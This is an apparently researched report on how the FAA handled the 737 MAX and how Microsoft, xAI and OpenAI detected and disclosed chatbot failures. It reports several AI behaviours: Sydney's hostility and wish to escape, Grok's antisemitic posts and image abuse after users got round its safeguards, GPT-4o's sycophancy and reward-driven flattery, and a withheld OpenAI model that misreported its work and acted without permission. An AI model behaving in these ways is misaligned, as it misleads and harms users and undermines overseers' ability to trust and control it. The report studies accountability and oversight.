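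The National Academies' panel found TARAM's overall structure reasonable but criticized mainly its inputs and how the FAA handled uncertainty about them. The agency's guidance compares a single best estimate with the threshold and provides no error range, so a board could see an estimate of 15.4 crashes without seeing how much that estimate would change if crews performed worse. The handbook's accident rates came from 2002 to 2006, and the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method left. The panel's 13 recommendations included measuring how crews perform in a wide range of conditions, accounting for uncertainty, and having outsiders check the analysis after serious incidents. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* reported that the recommendations came with timelines of six to 18 months.

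### Should the FAA have grounded the fleet in December?

Dickson defended the FAA before Congress, saying that it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately. He said the agency had already issued the directive and decided that Boeing must change the design by the time the analysis was ready. TARAM was only one of the FAA's tools, and according to FlightGlobal, Dickson said its purpose in this case was to help decide how quickly to require the fix. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

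The 15 crashes were projected over 30 years or more without a repair, which nobody planned. Critics often quote the figure as if the FAA had agreed to it, which is unfair. If the one-in-100 assumption had been right, another crash before July would have been unlikely.

DeFazio nevertheless accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with travelers' lives. In *Statement of Michael Stumo*, Stumo (2020), whose daughter died on flight 302, argued that people could debate what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the Lion Air crash, but that they had "no excuse" after it. The House staff report that Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes, each with the old software. Continuing deliveries is perhaps the hardest decision to defend, because holding back new aircraft would have limited exposure to the risk without forcing airlines to cancel existing flights.

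Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, confirmed to the House staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. On February 14, 2019, he briefed DeFazio and Larsen on the Lion Air crash, and they recalled that the FAA had described it as a "one-off". The 15-crash estimate was hard to reconcile with that description, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

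Only the FAA's Administrator can ground a fleet, and the agency gives its engineers no set threshold for recommending it. The National Academies therefore considered it critical that the Administrator and senior staff see and understand the results when the consequences could be serious. The FAA would not tell House staff which senior officials had seen the December estimate. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's Inspector General later asked the FAA to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and that the agency agreed.

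### The second crash and the grounding

On March 11, 2019, the day after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or act. Its notice, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), put the MAX fleet at 387 aircraft worldwide, 74 of them registered in the United States. The FAA also said in the notice that it expected to make the MCAS changes mandatory by April.

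The FAA then received more detailed satellite tracking of the flight, which its staff worked on through March 12 and into the early hours of March 13. The track resembled that of the Lion Air aircraft. Later on March 13, wreckage showed that flight 302 had been configured such that MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the MAX that day. FlightGlobal reported that a new TARAM analysis, finished on March 12, supported the decision.

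The FAA reasonably wanted evidence of a shared cause, since two crashes of the same model can be unrelated. But the December estimate gave it reason to be suspicious sooner. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another MCAS crash was about 1 in 100 with roughly 300 aircraft flying for a little over four months. A second MAX crash so soon, also shortly after takeoff, should have raised doubts about those assumptions even before the satellite data arrived.

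Cox told the committee about a similar earlier case, USAir flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. The cause was a fault that had brought down United Airlines flight 585 three years before. He thought investigators had not learned all they could from the United crash, and said the same about the Lion Air crash.

### What it took to return the MAX to service

The grounding lasted 20 months because the review after the second crash went far beyond the quick software change that Boeing and the FAA had expected. More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review.

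Some of the problems the reviewers found were unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing and the FAA identified a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabilizer and would require pilots to respond quickly. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), Boeing submitted a new software design that used both flight control computers at once, which then needed repeated testing. The reviewers also dealt with wiring that did not meet separation rules. A narrower fix might have been ready much earlier, but it would have left these problems in the aircraft.

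The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, with a new directive that replaced the one from 2018. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its owner had to:

- install new flight control software, which shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time;
- install new display software, so that the AOA Disagree alert works on every aircraft;
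- add the new and revised emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- reroute the stabilizer wiring;
- test both angle-of-attack sensors and make a readiness flight.

US airline pilots also had to complete special training, including time in a full flight simulator.

Families of the people killed on flight 302 questioned whether the MAX should have MCAS at all. The FAA answered that the aircraft needs it to meet the rules on how the controls feel near a stall, but can fly on and land safely if the system stops working. Switching MCAS off across the fleet in 2018 might have removed the immediate danger, but it would therefore have left every MAX in breach of those rules, and the FAA would have needed to grant an exception and show that the exception was safe.

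### What manufacturers have to tell the FAA

TARAM depends on information from manufacturers, who must report certain failures under 14 CFR 21.3. A manufacturer has 24 hours to report once it determines that a failure, malfunction or defect in its product has caused a listed event, such as a fire or a flight-control fault that interferes with normal control. It must also report any defect in a delivered product that it determines could cause such an event. The FAA keeps the reports in a database that its risk analysts use.

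The reporting deadline is strict, but it starts only when the manufacturer concludes that there is a problem to report. Boeing had decided in 2017 that the inoperative AOA Disagree alert did not affect safety, so in its view it had nothing to report. The rule also does not fit a feature that works as designed, and nothing had failed when Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the Inspector General found that Boeing mentioned the change to some FAA staff but minimized its significance, and that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

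Congress addressed this gap in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The National Academies describe its aims as stronger direct oversight by the FAA and new safety reporting requirements. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. They must update the agency when they discover anything that would materially change that information. The Act also requires manuals to describe such systems and explain what pilots should do when one fails, so a manufacturer could no longer leave a system like MCAS out of the manual.

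The Act left the form and timing of these disclosures to the FAA. In 2024 the agency implemented another part of the Act with a rule that requires aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. When manufacturers identify a hazard, they must also notify others who could help reduce it. The rule gave existing manufacturers three years to comply.

The disclosure duty also covers any failure that a manufacturer expects to be catastrophic, even if it has never happened in service. Boeing would probably have had to tell the FAA about its 2012 simulator test under that rule, six years before the agency assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

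## What did Microsoft and xAI know and disclose about Sydney and Grok?

On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned hostile. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot 11 weeks later, and within days people in other countries were getting similar replies. xAI had a much more public warning before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, because Grok had gone wrong on X that May and the company had promised new safeguards.

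### Sydney, from the forum post to the five-question limit

The user in India had compared Sydney to a robot named Sofia and wrote that the chatbot then "became rude". When the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen or care and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled what other people saw in February. In another reply, which Willison (2023) quoted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Sydney rejected the user's feedback and called itself "perfect and superior".

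A second user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), the customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

Microsoft launched the Bing preview on February 7, 2023. A little over a week later it published *The new Bing & Edge*, a mostly positive review of the first seven days. Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up, but it also disclosed that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies that did not fit its intended tone. It suspected that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company thought most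 people would never see the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

Microsoft's warning was quick and fairly specific about when the trouble tended to start and what Microsoft thought was causing it, but it was much too mild. Users reading about an unintended "style" would not have expected the conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published on February 16. The chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him.

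On February 17, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its answer as a turn. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* quoted Microsoft's explanation that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within a week, Microsoft had raised the caps to six and 60, announced that it would raise the daily cap to 100, and said it would let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. Bing also began declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

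The cap suited the problem Microsoft had described, since a conversation that has to end after five or six questions can't reach 15. The higher limits kept most of that margin. The cap would have helped less if provocation mattered more than length. The forum complaint gave some reason to think it did, because the user blamed the comparison with Sofia rather than the length of the chat. Microsoft published no evidence to distinguish between its two suspected causes.

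### Did Microsoft know in November 2022?

On February 19, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The next day, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the forum thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

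When reporters asked about Sydney, Microsoft said it was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had started testing in India in late 2020. It said that what it learned there had helped inform its work on the new Bing.

The point about earlier models has some merit, since a new model may not behave like the one it replaces. But the tests began in late 2020, and Microsoft did not say in its statement which model the user in India was talking to two years later, or how much that model differed from the one released in February. If lessons from the Indian tests helped shape the new Bing, complaints from those tests were relevant to it too.

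It is harder to say that one forum post made Microsoft aware of the problem. A company with a support forum receives many complaints, some mistaken or invented, and a representative who has to ask whether a post concerns Bing can't judge whether it describes a serious fault. There is no public evidence that anyone who understood the chatbot read the post before the launch. By contrast, Boeing's own engineers had reviewed the inoperative cockpit alert in 2017 and decided that the fix could wait.

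The complaint therefore seems to have given Microsoft grounds for suspicion, which it failed to follow up. Microsoft gained knowledge of the behavior in mid-February, when it described the behavior itself. It is still responsible for the missed warning, because it ran both the test and the forum and could have made sure that complaints about the test reached the people in charge of it. If the law counted only what senior staff had read, a company could protect itself by never telling its support desk what it was testing.

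Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may well be right about the lab, since Microsoft had not expected such long chats. But the company had also tested the chatbot outside the lab, on members of the public in India, at least one of whom had reported the problem.

Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but she argued that they should have known chatbots go wrong when users provoke them, as Microsoft's own Tay had in 2016. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before release and built ways to measure them. Neither point settles what Microsoft knew about Sydney in particular. Knowing that chatbots in general can be offensive gives a company reason to look for problems, but little to warn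 users about beyond the obvious.

Matsakis also objected that Microsoft had not initially revealed the tests in India or what it had learned from them. This is the clearest gap in the company's disclosures. If Microsoft had mentioned in its February post that an earlier version had become hostile to a tester, readers could have judged whether the problem occurred only in long chats. Microsoft's forum has since been taken down, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

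### Grok's May failure and xAI's promises

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. It did not name the person or explain the motive.

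xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to keep employees from altering the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that its automatic systems missed.

On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Because of the first promise, anyone could see two days later that Grok's published prompt had a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

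### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok on X. In the following hours, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game version of him. Maginative reports that when a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it gave a name and added an antisemitic remark about the surname. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok chose Hitler and then approved of camps.

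xAI later said that it had noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and begun investigating immediately. The update was live for 16 hours, which means that the company disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. So at least three hours passed between discovery and the pause, and perhaps many more. During that time xAI was working out which instructions were responsible, but it did not need the answer in order to switch off the replies. Its apology gave no reason for the wait.

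By about 6 p.m. that day, xAI had posted that it was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the statement, in which xAI also thanked X's users for helping it to "quickly identify and update the model". On July 9, Musk explained it differently, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. His explanation does not fit the screenshot exchange, where the user had asked only who the person was. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the same day.

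The full explanation came on July 12, with an apology for "horrific behavior". xAI said the July 7 update had accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions. Its engineers had removed instructions one at a time to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation, and Engadget reproduced the three they blamed:

- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
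- Another told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its answer.
- The last told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging, and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to follow the views already in a thread, including hate speech. The company had deleted the old code, reorganized the system "to prevent further abuse", and published the new prompt.

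xAI gave a more detailed account than Microsoft had given of Sydney. It disclosed when the change was made, how long it lasted, and which words it held responsible. But readers could not have found the fault in the published prompt beforehand, because the outdated instructions came in through other code. xAI also did not explain why the old instructions were still there, who had written them, or whether anyone had tested the update. It did not blame the "politically incorrect" line of July 6, although it had also removed that line on July 8.

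xAI made the announcement through Grok's own account on X, which confused matters further. The chatbot was soon using the same account to tell users that a bug had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". A reader had no easy way to tell which posts the company's staff had written and which the chatbot had generated.

### Was the model to blame?

xAI said in its apology that the cause was independent of the language model underneath Grok. On the same day, in a post that Maginative reproduced, Musk wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large general model on which a company builds its chatbot, so Musk was pointing at the weights and the data behind them. He expected the next version to be much better.

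Musk was complaining about Grok's politics in general, saying it was hard to avoid both "MechaHitler" and answers he considered too left-wing. He may not have meant to explain what happened on July 8, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had nothing to do with it.

The two statements can be reconciled if each describes part of the cause. If removing the line about offending people stopped the antisemitic posts, then the posts depended on that line. But the line may not have been enough to produce them, since a different model given the same words might have made only rude jokes. An instruction to be blunt does not mention Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from the posts Grok was reading or from its training. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and threads to several other models, but it published no such comparison.

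xAI's deletion of the old instructions fixed the problem only if they were the sole cause. If Grok's weights also contributed, another instruction or a determined user could still bring out the same behavior.

### The sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could post a photograph of a real person, sometimes a child, and have Grok alter it to show the person undressed or in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

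Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. In mid-January, X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept investigating.

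The measures were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some may have predated the restrictions, which limited what users could make but did not necessarily remove existing content. But instructions for getting around the limits were also circulating openly.

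SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, said in a statement quoted by Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) that the users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to bypass its safeguards. Vergnolle argues instead that xAI had removed the safeguards or never built them, because it wanted speed and an edgy product, and points out that the company had advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos.

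If Vergnolle is right, the image episode is more like MCAS than Sydney, because the company would have designed the feature and accepted the danger. SpaceX says users worked aggressively to defeat its protections, which is hard to reconcile with reports that a plain request often worked. No court has yet ruled on the question.

### How governments responded

Governments did little about the antisemitic posts at the time. In July 2025, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's offensive remarks about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some Grok content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. The main laws requiring AI companies to report incidents had not yet taken effect. Governments responded much more strongly to the images, but the main cases were still undecided in early December 2026.

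| Authority | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material | Narrowed on October 14, 2026; no findings yet |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service | Opened January 26, 2026; undecided |
| Paris prosecutors and judges | Suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and other matters | Investigating judges took over in May 2026 |
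| Virginia and Oregon | Whether Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards | Lawsuits filed November 23, 2026 |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have internet providers block a site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X was open to users who had not proved their age. X changed its systems at once. The problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok, so Ofcom dropped it to concentrate on illegal content. Digital Policy Alert lists an audit in February and March, in which Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok using their own accounts.

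The UK investigation does not cover xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots, so the regulator is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on the social network. The investigation covers deepfakes that people make with Grok and post on X, but Ofcom has much less power over those made on Grok's own website and never posted.

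The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk that the company had under control. She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. The European Commission is also investigating whether X should have submitted a special risk assessment before it added Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

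The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, and the company is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. Regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks, which they said could expose users to scams, as Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The fine was not for anything Grok did. The EU has also banned AI tools for creating fake nude images, effective from the start of December 2026.

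The French case is the only criminal one of the four. It began as an investigation into suspected abuse of algorithms and fraudulent use of data, and prosecutors later extended it to Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that police searched X's Paris office on February 3. Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors then asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Musk had called the original accusations politically motivated.

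The American suits rely on consumer law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the argument that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by designing and launching Grok without proper safeguards. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* adds the claim that X misled millions of Virginians by assuring them that their data and images would be safe. In papers for its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

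### Did the July promises hold?

xAI's narrowest promise in July 2025 was to delete the outdated instructions, and there are no reports that those lines came back. Its broader assurances did not last. In November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. That was exactly the kind of post that a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts" should have stopped. French investigators added Holocaust denial to their case.

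The image episode is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because xAI had apologized for what Grok wrote, and a company can repair a text chatbot and still release a dangerous image tool. But xAI had also said it had rebuilt the whole system to prevent further abuse, and within six months people were using Grok to abuse others on a far larger scale.

Staffing may explain part of this. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least four full-time employees. xAI could not have kept its May promise to provide monitors unless they belonged to another team that those documents did not count. In its July apology, the company also did not say whether the July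 7 update had gone through the review it had promised two months earlier.

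## How did OpenAI detect and reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. About five days later, it had returned all users to an earlier version. Some of its testers had doubts about the update before launch, and the earlier version was also too sycophantic.

After the update, when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also led ChatGPT to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

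### How several small changes could make flattery win

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it to be a useful assistant. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, it answers many prompts, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

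The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT whether to spend $20,000 of savings on a beach stall selling hot soup in July. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal but 4 on user approval, because few people enjoy hearing that their plan is bad. A flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on user approval. The main signal starts as 90% of the total reward, and each of three changes shifts 10 percentage points from it to user approval.

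| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Weight of user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| One | 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Two | 70% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Three | 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

An engineer who tested any one change alone would see the candid answer score much higher than the flattering one, but with all three changes in place the flattering answer scores higher, and training then pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and some of its changes, such as the newer data, may have worked in other ways.

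User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to rate an answer when they read it, before they have tried its advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit the quirks of the people judging it, so that its answers look better without being better.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is limited. The company did not publish any experiment in which it retrained the model with one change removed at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered. It said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

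### The testers who thought the model felt off

The fullest account of the launch decision is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

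HH also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, not ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

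The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy. It measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also partly trained the model on, so a flattering model was likely to do well.

Experienced OpenAI staff also talked to each new model before launch, a step the company called a "vibe check". According to its May 2 account, some of these testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

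Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss sycophancy. This account and OpenAI's could both be accurate if nobody included that word in the formal test results. Still, OpenAI's account suggests a vague unease, when some of its staff had apparently named the problem before the launch.

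OpenAI launched the update despite testers' concerns about its tone because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had some reason to proceed, since a company that held back every update whose tone a tester disliked would release very little. But it could have checked the testers' concerns by building and running a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's own published guidelines already discouraged the behavior. The test would have delayed the update by a week or two, with little harm to users, who already had a working model.

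OpenAI had other warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails had put this new behavior "on our radar".

Also in March, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that the chatbot harmed them, because people who were already struggling may have used it more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers considered prompting users to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.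 The company did not return to the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

OpenAI had good grounds for suspicion before it released the update. Specialists in how ChatGPT should sound had doubts about it, and the people who decided on the launch knew this and overruled them. Microsoft's warning about Sydney, by comparison, had been a single forum post.

### From the first complaints to the rollback

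| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended; changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a longer account |

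Users began complaining right away. OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching their feedback and its own data before it acted. The wait was not unreasonable, because people often dislike a new version at first and some get used to it.

OpenAI depended heavily on complaints, though. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. People who found the flattery ridiculous posted about it, but the users most likely to act on it were those who believed it, and they had no reason to complain.

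Once OpenAI had decided to act, it could apply a new system prompt within hours, without retraining, to reduce the worst effects. The rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. On the same Monday, the teams that worked on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to look for the cause, and they concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. With Grok that July, xAI looked for the cause before making a fix.

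### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It expected this one to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce the change, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Altman did post on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users who missed the post might have thought ChatGPT's unusual enthusiasm that Saturday reflected the quality of their ideas rather than a change to the model.

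In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users that it had removed the update and had relied too much on short-term feedback. It acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could cause distress and promised to change its training and let more users try models before release. It did not mention the testers' doubts.

Three days later, in its May 2 account, OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled its own experts, and it described the timeline and the gaps in the launch process. Few companies volunteer such an admission, and neither Microsoft nor xAI made a comparable one about Sydney or Grok. OpenAI also described the danger as more serious than it had before, naming mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior as safety concerns.

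OpenAI does not appear to have told affected users individually. Neither account mentions a message to them, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report one. The company could presumably have identified who had used the update, and a short notice inside ChatGPT would have reached many people who never read its website. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI wrote that many had come to rely on it for "deeply personal advice". Some of them may have quit a job or ended a relationship that weekend with the chatbot's encouragement, and the rollback gave them no reason to reconsider.

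### Was the restored version also sycophantic?

OpenAI said the earlier version gave "more balanced responses". This was probably true compared with HH, the update it had withdrawn, but Altman had also written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

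*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored model as a version dated November 20, 2024. The newspaper's account is more convincing. OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT-4o version", which is unlikely to mean a five-month-old model if there was another update in March.

If the Times is right, the rollback ended about five days of extreme flattery but left a milder form in place. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In April the company had promised further fixes, so GPT-4o may have improved somewhat before August.

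Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The reporters did not sort the cases by model version, so nobody can say how many, if any, involved the April update. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis while using it regardless of what it told them. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

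OpenAI could have gone back to a version from before March, but the chatbot would have been weaker at coding for a few months. That tradeoff is hard to judge because OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic GG, the version it restored, was. OpenAI's launch process did not yet include a sycophancy test, so the company may not have had a good way to compare the versions when choosing between them.

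### Has OpenAI blocked launches over behavior since?

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company gave customers a choice of personalities. The managers who would have to block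 a launch were also under orders to increase use, though none of this shows that OpenAI released a model that had failed its behavior tests.

By September 2026 OpenAI had made its procedure stricter. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model does what people want, that could block even internal use of a model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI had released the model although its written reasoning was a weaker guide to what it was doing. Despite this known weakness, OpenAI called the model its most aligned so far and said it was more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within what users had authorized.

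The clearest case came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to proceed without asking permission. At times it used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

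This was a change in practice for OpenAI. In May 2025 it wrote that it mostly used its deception tests to track progress rather than to block a launch. Sixteen months later, deception was one reason it stopped a more capable model that was days or weeks from release.

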